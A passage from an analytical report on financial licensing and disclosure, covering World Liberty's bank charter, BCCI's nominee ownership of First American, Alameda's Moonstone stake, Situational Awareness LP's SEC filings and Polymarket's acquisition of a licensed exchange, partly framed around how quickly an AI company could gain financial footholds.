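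If each of the three investors owned 30 percent of WLTC Holdings (the real figures are confidential), each would vote 9.9 percent, or 29.7 percent in all, and management would vote the other 60.3 percent that they own. The majority would pass from the investors to management, which could then keep itself in office. Management here means Zach Witkoff, the investors' business partner. The investors would still keep 90 percent of the profits, because the limit applies only to votes.

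A bank examiner can easily check some of these promises by reading the share register, the minutes and the voting records, which would show a nomination by DT Marks or a vote of 15 percent. The promise not to influence management is much harder to check, because Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff are partners in World Liberty Financial and have ordinary reasons to discuss USD1 at any time. Such a conversation would break the promise if it steered the bank, and an examiner would have to know what they had said to tell whether it did.

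To make the promise easier to test, a regulator could require the bank's officers to log their contacts with the three investors, and both sides to certify every year that they had kept to the terms. It could also check whether the bank pays its affiliates more than the market price, places reserves with institutions linked to the investors, or treats customers linked to them better than others. The checks on the bank's conduct would work even if nobody recorded the conversations.

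These checks depend on who carries them out. A presidential appointee heads the OCC, which Schleifer considers arguably less insulated from the White House than the Federal Reserve. To enforce the commitment, the OCC would have to accuse a company that the president's son runs. Bank examination reports are confidential, so outsiders would probably hear of a breach only if the OCC issued a public order. A passivity commitment is therefore most useful when the investor has no power over the regulator.

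### Business without a charter

World Liberty could run its stablecoin, USD1, without waiting for a decision on its bank application. Common Dreams, quoting Reuters, reports that a licensed partner, the crypto custody company BitGo, issued USD1 and held the dollars behind it. BitGo was a state trust company, and on December 12, 2025 the OCC (2025) conditionally approved its conversion into a national trust bank.

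USD1 had more than $3.3 billion in circulation when World Liberty Financial announced its application in January. By the day of the approval, that had grown by about a fifth to over $4 billion, according to the company. USD1's best-known transaction came before the application. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm, would use USD1 for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. ABC News reports that the deal came under scrutiny after the Trump administration agreed to supply the UAE with American AI chips, despite earlier concerns that the chips might reach China.

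Working through a licensed partner avoids most of the delay and much of the disclosure. The authority that licenses BitGo reviews BitGo's owners and managers, not World Liberty's. Because World Liberty is a customer, BitGo has to identify its owners under money-laundering rules, but it doesn't have to name them publicly.

Under this arrangement, the unlicensed company has to share the income with its partner, which can end the contract, and the partner's regulator can press the partner to drop the company. With its own charter, World Liberty would control the issuing and the reserves itself. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Greenlights World Liberty Financial Bank Charter* reports that the approval will let the president's family keep interest earned on corporate transactions. The 221-day wait therefore delayed a more profitable version of a business that was already running.

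An AI company that wanted to offer payments could also contract with a licensed partner, and its lead would shrink only by the time it took to negotiate the contract. The licensing authority would examine the company's owners only if the company later wanted to offer payments without the partner.

### Before the bank can open

Before the OCC gives final approval, World Liberty must, among other requirements, raise at least $20 million of core capital, hold enough money for 180 days of expenses and hire a qualified internal audit manager, according to Banking Dive and Crowdfund Insider's *World Liberty Trust Company Secures Preliminary Conditional Approval* (2026). It must also have controls against money laundering and sanctions violations.

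The $20 million of capital is small relative to the business. In its application, the company asked the OCC to exclude the USD1 reserves from its leverage ratio. If $4 billion of reserves were included, a 12 percent ratio like Erebor's would require about $480 million of capital. A smaller sum is easier for a few investors to provide and leaves officials with less money to trace.

On September 10, Schleifer described final approval as still pending. By mid-November, World Liberty was no longer in the OCC's *Digital Assets Licensing Applications*, a list of pending cases, but an application can leave such a list after a preliminary decision. Neither the company nor the OCC appears to have announced a final approval, so in early December 2026 the bank was probably still preparing to open. If it took as long as Erebor did to go from preliminary approval to opening, it would open on December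 8.

Warren and her colleagues have drafted a bill that would prohibit presidents from owning or controlling banks. Schleifer thought it unlikely to advance in the current Congress. Even with Democratic majorities from January 2027, the bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, while a subpoena for the full ownership chart would need neither.

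## BCCI and First American: a bank held through nominees

Officials who reviewed World Liberty's bank could see an ownership chart that the public could not. In 1981 the Federal Reserve Board, which supervises companies that own American banks, also had a list of everyone said to be buying a group of banks based in Washington, DC, and had questioned four of them in person. The list was false because several of the buyers were nominees for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), and the Board needed more than nine years to get proof.

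### The bids that failed

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. It grew to about $20 billion in assets and operated in 69 countries. *The Federal Reserve's Views on BCCI*, testimony that Corrigan, Mattingly and Taylor of the Federal Reserve gave to Congress in September 1991, blamed BCCI's structure for much of what followed. Its parent company was in Luxembourg, which did not supervise holding companies, and its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. No authority supervised the whole group.

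Abedi wanted an American bank partly for its deposit insurance. In *BCCI in the United States*, a chapter of their report to the Senate, Kerry and Brown (1992) explain that BCCI needed constant growth to cover its losses and lack of capital, but could not legally take deposits from Americans.

BCCI first tried to enter New York banking in the mid-1970s, through a young Pakistani who applied to buy the small Chelsea Bank. He reported assets of $4.5 million, $3 million of which was a loan from his sister, and an income of about $34,000 a year. Because he said he would rely on BCCI for advice, the state's banking superintendent, John Heimann, looked into BCCI. Heimann found that it had no main regulator and two separate auditors, and he put the application on hold. A second bid, through a second nominee, ended the same way.

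Abedi's next target was Financial General Bankshares, a Washington company that owned banks in several states when federal law generally prohibited that. BCCI could not buy it openly because Bank of America, a Californian bank, owned about a quarter of BCCI and could not legally acquire banks in other states, even indirectly.

The Federal Reserve Board (1991) charged that BCCI had bought almost 20 percent of Financial General between December 1977 and February 1978 in the names of four clients: Kamal Adham, a former head of Saudi intelligence; Faisal al-Fulaij, a Kuwaiti businessman; and two sons of the ruler of Abu Dhabi. Each held slightly less than 5 percent, the level above which a shareholder must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On January 30, 1978, a BCCI officer reminded Abedi by telex that BCCI's name must not appear as the financier of most of the purchases.

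A week later Bert Lance, a former budget director to President Carter who was working with BCCI, told Financial General's shareholders that the group held 20 percent and wanted control. Financial General sued on February 17, and the SEC sued on March 17. The investors settled with the SEC the same day without admitting anything, and promised to make an offer for all the shares. On April 27 a federal court found that BCCI's agents had tried to buy far more shares than Abedi then had clients for.

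The investors formed a new company, Credit and Commerce American Holdings (CCAH), which applied to the Board on October 19, 1978 for permission to take over Financial General. Financial General's managers opposed the bid, and Maryland's attorney general concluded that state law did not allow hostile takeovers of Maryland banks. On February 16, 1979, the Board dismissed the application on that ground without ruling on who the investors were.

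### What the Board asked

Financial General's managers settled with the group in July 1980, after the group raised its price. CCAH applied again on November 25, naming 14 investors who would buy 100,000 shares at $1,800 each, for a total of $180 million. Adham would be the largest investor, with 19 percent.

The Board wanted to know whether the money was the investors' own and whether BCCI had any part in the purchase. It collected financial statements from the investors, statements from the largest ones on the source of their funds, and letters from Adham's banks. It also asked the CIA, the State and Commerce Departments, the SEC and a foreign bank supervisor for information. None of the agencies that ran background checks reported anything adverse.

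The applicants said in writing that BCCI owned no shares, directly or indirectly, and would not lend anyone the money to buy them. Their lawyer, Robert Altman, wrote that no shareholder was acting as an unidentified agent for somebody else. The OCC, which supervised several of the banks, dropped its earlier concerns because of these assurances but called the commitment "critical, both now and in the future."

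On April 23, 1981, the Board held a hearing, which was unusual. Virginia's chief bank regulator, Sidney Bailey, opposed the purchase, partly because the price had little relation to the shares' book value or to their market price before the takeover began. He suspected that the buyers had a motive other than investment.

The Board's lawyer, Robert Mannion, asked Adham and Fulaij how they had each invested in the same American company through the same adviser without knowing about each other. Adham answered that such coincidences happened in their part of the world. Mannion also asked why Credit and Commerce American Holdings had a name so like BCCI's. Clark Clifford, a former secretary of defense who represented the investors with Altman, replied that banks in the Persian Gulf often used those words. Adham assured the Board that none of the investors would agree "to be a cover for somebody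 else."

The Board approved the purchase on August 25, 1981, 273 days after the second application. New York's regulators at first refused, mainly because the investors' home countries did not give American banks similar access, but they approved it on March 2, 1982. The deal closed on April 16, according to the Board's charges (Corrigan and colleagues give April 19), and Financial General became First American. Almost 17 months had passed since the second application, much longer than any AI lead measured so far.

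### Why the answers passed

The Board mainly checked whether the investors could afford their shares, and several plainly could. A wealthy nominee can pass this test as easily as a wealthy owner, whereas the young man in New York had failed it immediately. Even so, some of the evidence was weak. The proof of Adham's wealth was a certificate in which a Saudi accountant estimated it at $134 million, "without any responsibility."

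Corrigan and colleagues told Congress that the Bank Holding Company Act does not let the Board refuse an application on suspicion or rumor, and that it had no grounds to refuse this one. Kerry and Brown, in *The Regulators*, another chapter of their report, concluded that the Board had "substantial circumstantial evidence" of BCCI's role and set it aside because of the assurances. Their argument is stronger, since the court's April 1978 finding was more than rumor. Even so, to refuse the application, the Board would have had to rely on an inference that every witness denied under questioning.

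Kerry and Brown found that the Board also relied on the reputations of Clifford and Baldwin Tuttle, a former Federal Reserve lawyer on the investors' side who had once been Mannion's superior. The OCC had more information about BCCI's possible use of nominees but, through an oversight, did not pass it on.

The investors promised to stay out of management, much as World Liberty's investors did in their passivity commitments. Holders of more than half the shares gave Stuart Symington, a former senator, their votes for five years. This kept power from the named investors, but the problem was BCCI, for which they were nominees. Clifford became chairman of First American, and he and Altman were also BCCI's lawyers. The Board had accepted that BCCI could go on advising the shareholders, so contact between the bank and BCCI did not look suspicious.

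### How the concealment held

BCCI lent the nominees the money for their shares and privately agreed that they need not repay it. It kept the power to vote and sell the shares and the right to any profit, and it paid the nominees fees. Adham, who had promised to use his own money, borrowed $13,110,118 from BCCI to complete his purchase. CCAH's share register listed only the nominees. BCCI kept the private agreements in its offices abroad, some in the rooms of Abedi and his deputy, Swaleh Naqvi.

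BCCI owned at least 25 percent of CCAH in 1982 and about 60 percent by 1991. Part of the increase came through four share issues between 1983 and 1989, which raised about $390 million. The shareholders looked like good owners to bank examiners because they kept adding capital and took no dividends, as they had promised.

The CIA told the Treasury about BCCI's ownership of First American in 1985 and 1986, but the Treasury did not tell the Federal Reserve Board. In December 1988, an Internal Revenue Service agent investigating BCCI for money laundering mentioned the alleged ownership to a Board official. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond then carried out a review and asked Altman to write to the president of each First American bank about its dealings with BCCI. The presidents reported nothing unusual. They may well have been truthful, because the evidence was in the nominees' loan files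 and not in the banks.

In December 1989 Board staff asked Altman about loans from BCCI to the shareholders. He forwarded the question to BCCI, and Naqvi denied that the bank had financed the purchase. In January 1990 BCCI made a plea agreement with federal prosecutors in the money-laundering case and accepted a $14 million fine. According to *The BCCI Affair*, the summary of the Senate report, the agreement discouraged BCCI's officials from disclosing what they knew about First American.

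### What broke it

The loans eventually exposed BCCI. The nominees did not repay them, so they stayed on BCCI's books, and its auditors, Price Waterhouse, had to judge whether they were worth anything. The auditors described the loans in a report dated October 3, 1990. A confidential source told the office of Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who was also investigating, about the report, and his office informed the Board. The auditors at first refused access, but a Federal Reserve official read the report in London on December 10. It listed more than $1 billion in unpaid loans for which BCCI held CCAH shares as collateral. The Board opened a formal investigation, with subpoena powers, on January 4, 1991.

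Corrigan and colleagues attributed the discovery to the Federal Reserve's persistence. Senators Kerry and Brown credited Morgenthau, and thought the Board might never have learned of the loans without him. The officials' own chronology supports the senators on the main point, because the tip about the auditors' report came from Morgenthau's office. The Bank of England knew about the loans in the spring of 1990 but withheld the information from the Board, which the senators estimated delayed the Board by about eight months.

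BCCI agreed on March 4, 1991 to sell its CCAH shares, but regulators in several countries seized the bank on July 5, before it had sold them. On July 29 the Board announced a $200 million penalty against BCCI and its affiliates and began proceedings to bar nine people from American banking. Morgenthau obtained indictments of BCCI, Abedi and Naqvi the same day.

The cases against individuals took years longer. The Federal Reserve Board's *Combined Orders to Cease and Desist* (1997) covers the $37 million fine and lifetime ban for Ghaith Pharaon, a Saudi businessman who had fronted for BCCI at other banks. Clifford and Altman, who maintained that BCCI had deceived them too, settled with the Board in February 1998 without admitting the charges.

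### What Congress changed

GAO, the audit office of Congress, pointed out that BCCI never applied for permission to control an American bank. Officials therefore never reviewed the fitness of the real buyer. States could also license a foreign bank's offices without federal approval, and BCCI had opened offices in several states.

Congress responded with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, part of a larger banking law of December 19, 1991. According to GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996), the Act set minimum standards for foreign banks seeking to enter or expand in the country and gave the Federal Reserve more authority over them. A foreign banking organization must now apply before it acquires more than 5 percent of a US bank (Federal Reserve Board, 1992). Foreign banks must also report loans secured by 25 percent or more of an insured bank's stock, a requirement directly relevant to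 BCCI's method.

A lender working with nominees can withhold that report as easily as BCCI gave false answers in 1981, when the secret purchase was already illegal. Under the new rules, a second BCCI would have to lie in more documents and to more authorities, which would give prosecutors more false statements to charge. Corrigan and colleagues acknowledged that such a law could not rule out another fraud.

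### Buying an existing bank today

Two federal laws cover most purchases of existing banks. One, the Change in Bank Control Act, applies to individuals as well as companies. A buyer has control if it can direct the bank's management or policies, or vote at least 25 percent of any class of voting shares. Regulators presume control at 10 percent or more if the bank's shares are registered with the SEC or if nobody else will hold more of that class, though the buyer may try to rebut the presumption. People who act together count as one buyer, so four friends with 5 percent each are treated as holding 20 percent.

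The buyer must give the regulator 60 days' written notice. The regulator can add 30 days, and then up to two further periods of 45 days if, for instance, the buyer has left out information or delayed the investigation. Once the notice is complete, the review can last at most 180 days, compared with the 242 days Erebor needed to open a new bank. If the regulator does nothing within the time limit, the buyer may go ahead, whereas an applicant for a new charter must wait for approval.

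Under the Federal Reserve's rule, in the version that the FDIC reproduced, the Board also presumes that anyone who acquires a defaulted loan secured by a bank's voting shares has acquired the shares. A lender therefore cannot easily use bad loans to collect a bank's stock without review.

A company needs the Federal Reserve Board's approval under the Bank Holding Company Act before taking control of a bank. The Act defines control as holding at least 25 percent of any class of voting shares, having the power to elect most of the directors, or having what the Board considers a controlling influence. An approved company must generally limit itself to banking and other financial business, so an AI developer could not buy control of an ordinary bank and keep selling models.

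An AI company's founder might be able to own a bank even if the company could not. As Corrigan and colleagues noted, the Bank Holding Company Act stops companies, but not individuals, from owning both banks and other businesses. Palmer Luckey, who founded a weapons maker, can therefore be a principal shareholder of Erebor, but the weapons maker could not control the bank. The Act also generally does not cover trust banks like the one World Liberty is setting up.

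### Alameda's 9.9 percent

Farmington State Bank, founded in 1887, served a small farming town in Washington State. In 2020 Jean Chalopin, chairman of Deltec Bank in the Bahamas, bought control of it through the company FBH, and the bank was later renamed Moonstone. In March 2022 FBH announced an $11.5 million investment from Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also ran the crypto exchange FTX. Alameda bought the shares in its own name, not through a nominee.

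The stake was supposedly 9.9 percent, just under the 10 percent that triggers a presumption of control. Chopra called it a sham in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*. The price implied that the business was worth about $115 million, or about 19 times the bank's equity. At the end of 2021, the bank had $6 million in equity and $18 million in total assets.

In *The enduring mystery of Moonstone Bank*, Schwartz (2023) calculated that Alameda owned well over 80 percent of the equity, because filings with the Federal Reserve showed the value of the common stock rising from $1.35 million to $13.4 million with Alameda's investment. That doesn't follow if the new shares cost far more than the old ones. For example, if the earlier owners had paid $1.35 million for 900 shares ($1,500 each) and Alameda paid $11.5 million for 100 new ones ($115,000 each), Alameda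 would have supplied about 90 percent of the money and received 10 percent of the votes. The filings do not prove that Alameda had control, but they leave open the question Bailey asked in 1981 of why anyone would pay so much.

FTX also deposited about $50 million at the bank, nearly three times the bank's total assets a few months earlier. A bank that depends so heavily on one customer has good reason to do what that customer wants. The percentage tests count only votes, but the Board can consider business dealings when deciding whether a company has a controlling influence.

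Regulators had imposed conditions on Chalopin's takeover and on the bank's later entry into the Federal Reserve System. Bankregblog's *Federal Reserve and Washington DFI Execute Enforcement Action with Moonstone Bank* lists among them yearly financial information about his Bahamian bank, a ban on loans to him or his family, and approval before Moonstone moved into digital assets. None of the conditions it lists concerned new shareholders.

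FBH had announced the investment publicly. But a former Federal Reserve official told Schwartz that so small a bank filed its paperwork only twice a year, which might explain how regulators missed the stake. The FDIC was not reviewing it either, because the bank had joined the Federal Reserve System, which replaced the FDIC as its federal supervisor. Even without that change, the FDIC's rules exempted purchases of holding-company shares from its review and left them to the Federal Reserve. Chopra proposed deleting that exemption.

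The press drew attention to the bank after FTX collapsed. GeekWire reports that two senators questioned the regulators after a New York Times article of November 23, 2022, eight months after the announcement. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) acted in August 2023, saying that the bank had changed its business plan without approval. The bank had agreed to help another company issue stablecoins in return for half of certain fees. According to American Banker's *Fed hits FTX-backed Farmington State Bank with cease and desist*, the order does not name FTX or Alameda. The bank, which had already agreed to sell its loans and deposits, closed on August 31. Whether Alameda should have applied for approval has not been publicly settled, but regulators could enforce the condition on the business plan, which an examiner could check against the bank's contracts.

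### How often nominees go undetected

BCCI made six known attempts to buy into American banks through nominees. Its record is the nearest thing to a count of such attempts' successes and failures.

| Target | Buyer on paper | What regulators did | When BCCI's role came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two New York banks, mid-1970s | Two nominees | Stopped both bids | During the review |
| National Bank of Georgia, 1978 | Pharaon | The OCC suspected him but let him buy | 1991 |
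| Financial General, 1982 | CCAH's investors | The Board suspected BCCI but approved | December 1990 |
| Independence Bank, California, 1985 | Pharaon | The FDIC approved, knowing he owned BCCI shares | 1991 |
| CenTrust Savings Bank, Florida, 1988–89 | Pharaon and others | BCCI did not seek the approval it needed | 1991 |

Regulators stopped two of the six attempts and took between two and 13 years to establish the other four. Two in six is almost useless as a detection rate because all the attempts involved one buyer, BCCI, which is on the list only because it failed. BCCI also learned to use richer nominees after New York turned it down, and the last four discoveries were not independent, because one investigation led to the next.

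In Georgia, an OCC official who had met Pharaon wrote that he might be Abedi's "alter ego." The OCC still let the sale go ahead because the bank was in trouble and might not have found another buyer. The Board had similar doubts about Financial General. In both cases, officials suspected a nominee but lacked the proof, or a good enough alternative, to refuse. The power to obtain a foreign lender's records would help more in such cases than closer inspection of applicants.

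Corrigan and colleagues told Congress that fraud of this kind is "extremely difficult for any regulator to detect." They were explaining their own agency's failure, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, and they did not estimate how often such fraud goes undetected. Enforcement cases cannot provide that estimate, because they include only the nominees who were found. To estimate how many remain hidden, investigators would have to choose approved owners at random and trace their money to its source.

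## Situational Awareness LP: investing on knowledge of AI

Situational Awareness LP is a San Francisco company that manages a hedge fund, a private fund for wealthy investors that can borrow to enlarge its bets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the company in 2024, the year he published a widely read essay of the same name about how quickly AI would advance. Anyone can look up who owns the company, whereas BCCI hid its ownership of First American for more than nine years. The case involves no allegation of wrongdoing. The company's filings let outsiders follow how fast a person can turn expertise in AI into capital.

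### From an essay to billions of dollars

The blogger kiankyars (2026) reconstructed the fund's history from public records. The fund took its first money on November 1, 2024, less than five months after the essay came out. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. By March 2026 the fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, with a usual minimum investment of $5 million. That month the company reported $9.28 billion under management, which includes assets bought with borrowed money.

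Borrowing then nearly destroyed the fund. Its assets peaked at $45 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. When AI stocks fell suddenly in July 2026, the fund's banks made margin calls, demanding more collateral. The fund had to sell its public stock portfolio to the investment firm Citadel, and its assets shrank to about $10 billion.

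Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* cites an investor letter reporting that the fund lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. An investment of $100 in January would therefore have grown to about $539 by the end of June and fallen to $188.50 three months later.

The fund's lenders, not a regulator, forced it to shrink. An adviser's registration does not limit how much its hedge fund may borrow, whereas Erebor's owners must supply capital equal to at least 12 percent of the bank's assets.

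### Registering as an adviser

An investment adviser is paid to advise others about securities or to manage their investments. Advisers with $100 million or more under management generally register with the SEC, and most smaller ones register with a state. An adviser whose only clients are private funds need not register while it manages less than $150 million in the United States. One that advises only venture capital funds need not register, whatever its size. Both kinds of exempt adviser must still report to the SEC.

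FINTRX's company profile, *Situational Awareness LP*, lists the firm as registered since February 24, 2025, which was 115 days after the fund's first sale. New fund managers often start before registering, because an adviser to private funds checks its size against the $150 million limit only once a year and gets time to apply after exceeding it.

Once an applicant has filed a complete Form ADV, the SEC has 45 days to grant the registration or begin proceedings to deny it. That is shorter than even the two-month gap between open and closed AI models measured in November 2026. The wait is short because the SEC, unlike the OCC, does not judge a business plan or require a minimum amount of capital.

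The instructions in the SEC's *Form ADV* require applicants to list their senior executives and anyone who directly owns 5 percent or more of the firm. If an owner is a company, applicants must also list its holders of 25 percent or more, and so on up the chain. They must also name anyone else who controls their management or policies. A false statement can lead to denial, revocation or prosecution.

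Situational Awareness's public Form ADV shows that Aschenbrenner owns between 50 and 75 percent of the firm and that Carl Shulman, its director of research, owns between 25 and 50 percent. World Liberty, by contrast, kept its ownership chart confidential when it applied for a bank charter. Form ADV names the owners of the management company but not the investors in the fund. The public learns only that the fund has about 81 investors and that people outside the United States hold about 14 percent of it.

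Applicants must also disclose the disciplinary history of the company, the people who control it and all employees except clerical staff. This history includes felony charges and convictions, violations of securities rules, and penalties imposed by courts, other regulators or exchanges. An applicant to the SEC may leave out events more than ten years old.

A registered adviser updates its Form ADV within 90 days of the end of each fiscal year, according to the SEC's *Electronic Filing for Investment Advisers on IARD*. The fund rose to $45 billion and fell to about $10 billion between two annual updates. Officials can learn more from Form PF, a confidential report on private funds. But in April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed raising the threshold for filing it from $150 million to $1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund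 Reporting Requirements* (2026).

### What quarterly holdings reports reveal

The public sees the fund's investments mainly through Form 13F, a quarterly list of holdings. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), an investment manager must file if it controlled at least $100 million of US-listed shares and certain related securities on the last trading day of any month in the year. Each report is due 45 days after the quarter ends.

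| End of quarter | Total reported | Put options | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $0.25 billion | none | $0.25 billion |
| March 2025 | $1.01 billion | none | $1.01 billion |
| June 2025 | $2.12 billion | $0.57 billion | $1.55 billion |
| September 2025 | $4.14 billion | $0.89 billion | $3.25 billion |
| December 2025 | $5.52 billion | $0.01 billion | $5.51 billion |
| March 2026 | $13.68 billion | $8.46 billion | $5.22 billion |

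The totals are easy to misread because bets against companies add to them. A put option gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the shares fall. Managers report an option at the value of the shares it covers, not at what they paid for it. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), the source of the last row, describes the portfolio as having more than doubled in three months, but without the puts it shrank slightly.

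The form does not cover short positions (bets on a fall, made by selling borrowed shares), options the manager has sold, shares listed only abroad, private companies, swaps, cash or most bonds. The holdings reported for December 2025 equaled only about 60 percent of the fund's gross assets, as kiankyars calculated. The fund's largest private investment, Anthropic, could not appear on the form before that company's stock market listing. Managers will have to report large short positions to the SEC in a separate monthly filing, but the SEC has postponed the first of these to February 2028, according to Toppan Merrill's *Navigating the new SEC Form SHO* (2024, since updated).

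The filings can also appear weeks after the date they describe. When the banks made their margin calls in July 2026, the newest public list showed what the fund had owned on March 31. The list for June 30 was not due until August 14, after the sale to Citadel. A manager can also ask the SEC to keep a position confidential for up to a year. In May 2026, when the fund's filing had not appeared by the deadline, investors speculated that the fund had asked for confidentiality, according to ForkLog's *Aschenbrenner's picks and shovels*. The filing appeared the following Monday.

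By September 30, 2026, the date covered by the latest filing, the fund had returned to the stock market and held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, and the filing does not show whether the fund sold before the drop. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, reported that the fund had lost 92 percent of its value in 2026, although the investor letter gave a gain of 88.5 percent through September. He appears to have mistaken a drop in reported holdings for a loss, but selling shares also reduces reported holdings.

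Large stakes in a single company become public sooner. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's shares generally has to report it within five business days, unless they qualify for a slower schedule for passive institutions. In August 2025 Situational Awareness reported owning 5.8 percent of Core Scientific, a data center company. The fund had paid $213 million for the shares. By October 14 it owned 9.4 percent.

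### Why brokers wait longer

A broker, which buys and sells securities for customers, goes through a much more thorough review. The SEC again has 45 days to grant the registration or begin proceedings to deny it, but most brokers must also join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA has 180 days to decide on a substantially complete application. Its staff examine the business plan, the source of the capital and the managers' experience, much as the OCC does for a bank. If FINRA misses the deadline, the applicant can ask FINRA's board to order a decision.

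Brokers must also fingerprint most of their directors, officers and employees for a check against the FBI's criminal records, which federal law does not require of advisers. A felony conviction in the past ten years disqualifies a person from working for a broker, as do certain misdemeanors and some regulatory orders. A broker needs FINRA's permission to employ such a person. An adviser with a similar conviction has to disclose it, and the SEC then decides whether to act.

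A 180-day review would last longer than most of the AI leads measured so far, unless the company bought a business that already had the license, as Polymarket and FTX did.

### Trading without a license

A company can profit from a stronger AI model by investing only its own money, without becoming an adviser or a broker. Under the Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is someone paid to advise others, so such a company is not one. It can open an account with a registered broker and start trading once the broker has checked its identity.

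The Investment Company Act may require a company to register as an investment company if it puts more than 40 percent of its assets, excluding cash and government bonds, into securities. But a private company can avoid registering if it has no more than 100 owners or if all its owners are very wealthy.

Family offices, which manage one family's wealth, give advice for pay, so they need their own exemption. A 2011 SEC rule exempts a family office from registration if it serves only family members and a few related clients, such as key employees. The family must own and control the office, which must not offer its services to the public. A founder who became rich through AI could manage billions of dollars this way without filing Form ADV.

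In 2024 the SEC tried to bring more of these traders under supervision by changing who counts as a dealer. A dealer buys and sells securities for its own account as a regular business, and must register and usually join FINRA. A trader who buys and sells for itself, but not as a regular business, needs no license. The new rules would have treated a company as a dealer if its trading regularly supplied liquidity, making it easier for others to buy and sell. A company would have met this standard if it regularly offered to both buy and sell the same security at close to the best prices, or if it earned most of its revenue from the difference between its buying and selling prices or from payments by trading venues.

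The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2024) warned that the rules might apply to family offices and fund managers with more than $50 million in assets. Industry groups for private funds and crypto sued, and in November 2024 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the rules. He held that the SEC had exceeded its powers by erasing the long-standing distinction between traders and dealers. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025.

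Even if the rules had survived, they would not have covered many investors who use AI. A company whose software traded rapidly on both sides of the market might have had to register, but one that used AI to choose stocks and then held them for months, as Situational Awareness often did, probably would not have.

### How long a trader can stay unnamed

The SEC identifies heavy traders under a 2011 rule. Anyone who trades at least $20 million or two million shares of US-listed stock in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month, must file Form 13H. The SEC assigns the trader a number, which brokers attach to its trades, and can then ask the brokers for the records. It does not approve or refuse anyone, and it keeps the filing confidential.

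Suppose a company starts trading its own money on January 4, 2027, the first trading day of the year.

| When | What the company must report | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first trade | Its identity and main owners | Its broker |
| Within about ten days of a $20 million trading day | Its name, affiliates, managers and brokers | The SEC |
| Within five business days of passing 5 percent of a listed company | Its stake in that company | Everyone |
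| By February 14, 2028 | Its US-listed holdings on December 31, 2027 | Everyone |

The last date is late because a new filer's first Form 13F covers the December quarter of the year in which it reaches $100 million. With $5 billion, the company could put $50 million into each of 100 companies worth more than $1 billion and stay below 5 percent of every one. In that case, the public would first see its name 406 days after it began trading. An AI lead of two to seven months could begin and end in that time, and holdings sold before the end of December would never appear on the form.

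The company could avoid filing Form 13F by holding less than $100 million of reportable securities on the last trading day of each month. A founder who trades only personal money never has to file one, because the SEC's definition of an investment manager excludes individuals who invest only for themselves. The SEC would probably still learn either trader's name within weeks through Form 13H, but that form does not list holdings or show that the trader has an unusually strong AI model.

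Archegos, the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, grew this way without AI. According to federal prosecutors, its positions grew to more than $160 billion in about a year. It held most of them through swaps, contracts in which a bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to its client. The banks listed the shares in their own 13F filings, and Archegos filed none. When prices fell in March 2021, it could not meet its margin calls, and the banks lost more than $10 billion. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

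Hwang's earlier hedge fund company, Tiger Asia, had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. He would have had to disclose that on Form ADV if Archegos had managed outsiders' money. Since November 2021, banks have had to report swaps of this kind, including the client's identity, to databases that the SEC can search, but the public version leaves out the names.

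## Polymarket and FTX: buying a company that already has the license

A company that cannot wait for a license can buy one that already has it. Polymarket, an online market where people bet on elections, sports and other events, bought QCEX, a small Florida exchange business, in July 2025. QCEX's exchange had received its license 12 days earlier. The crypto exchange FTX had bought several licensed companies in 2021 and 2022, before its founder's fraud came to light.

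Polymarket sells event contracts, which typically pay a fixed amount if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. American law treats them as derivatives. An exchange that offers them to the public needs a license from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar markets. The license is formally called a designation as a contract market.

### Polymarket's return

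Polymarket started without that license. In January 2022 the CFTC fined it $1.4 million and ordered it to close its markets and refund its users, according to PYMNTS's *Prediction Market Polymarket Begins Rolling Out US App*. Polymarket moved offshore and agreed to block Americans, but they regularly got around the ban, according to the Associated Press's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). The Justice Department and the CFTC then investigated whether Polymarket was still letting Americans trade. Both had closed their investigations by mid-July 2025, according to Axios's *Polymarket to return to U.S. after acquisition* (2025).

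QCEX consisted of an exchange called QCX and a clearinghouse called QC Clearing, which handles the money behind each trade. Their licensing overlapped with Polymarket's return as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 16, 2022 | QCX applies for an exchange license |
| December 17, 2024 | The CFTC registers QC Clearing |
| July 9, 2025 | The CFTC licenses QCX |
| July 16, 2025 | QCEX asks CFTC staff for relief from some reporting rules |
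| July 21, 2025 | Polymarket announces that it has bought QCEX's holding company |
| October 2025 | The exchange processes its first trades under Polymarket |
| November 24, 2025 | The CFTC amends the license to allow trading through brokers |
| December 3, 2025 | Polymarket starts admitting people from a waiting list |

QCX waited 1,119 days for its license, and Polymarket owned the exchange 12 days later. Fortune (2025) reports that the price was $112 million. Some of that paid for the clearinghouse and QCEX's technology, but the exchange had not yet had time to build a business, so the rest was probably for the license.

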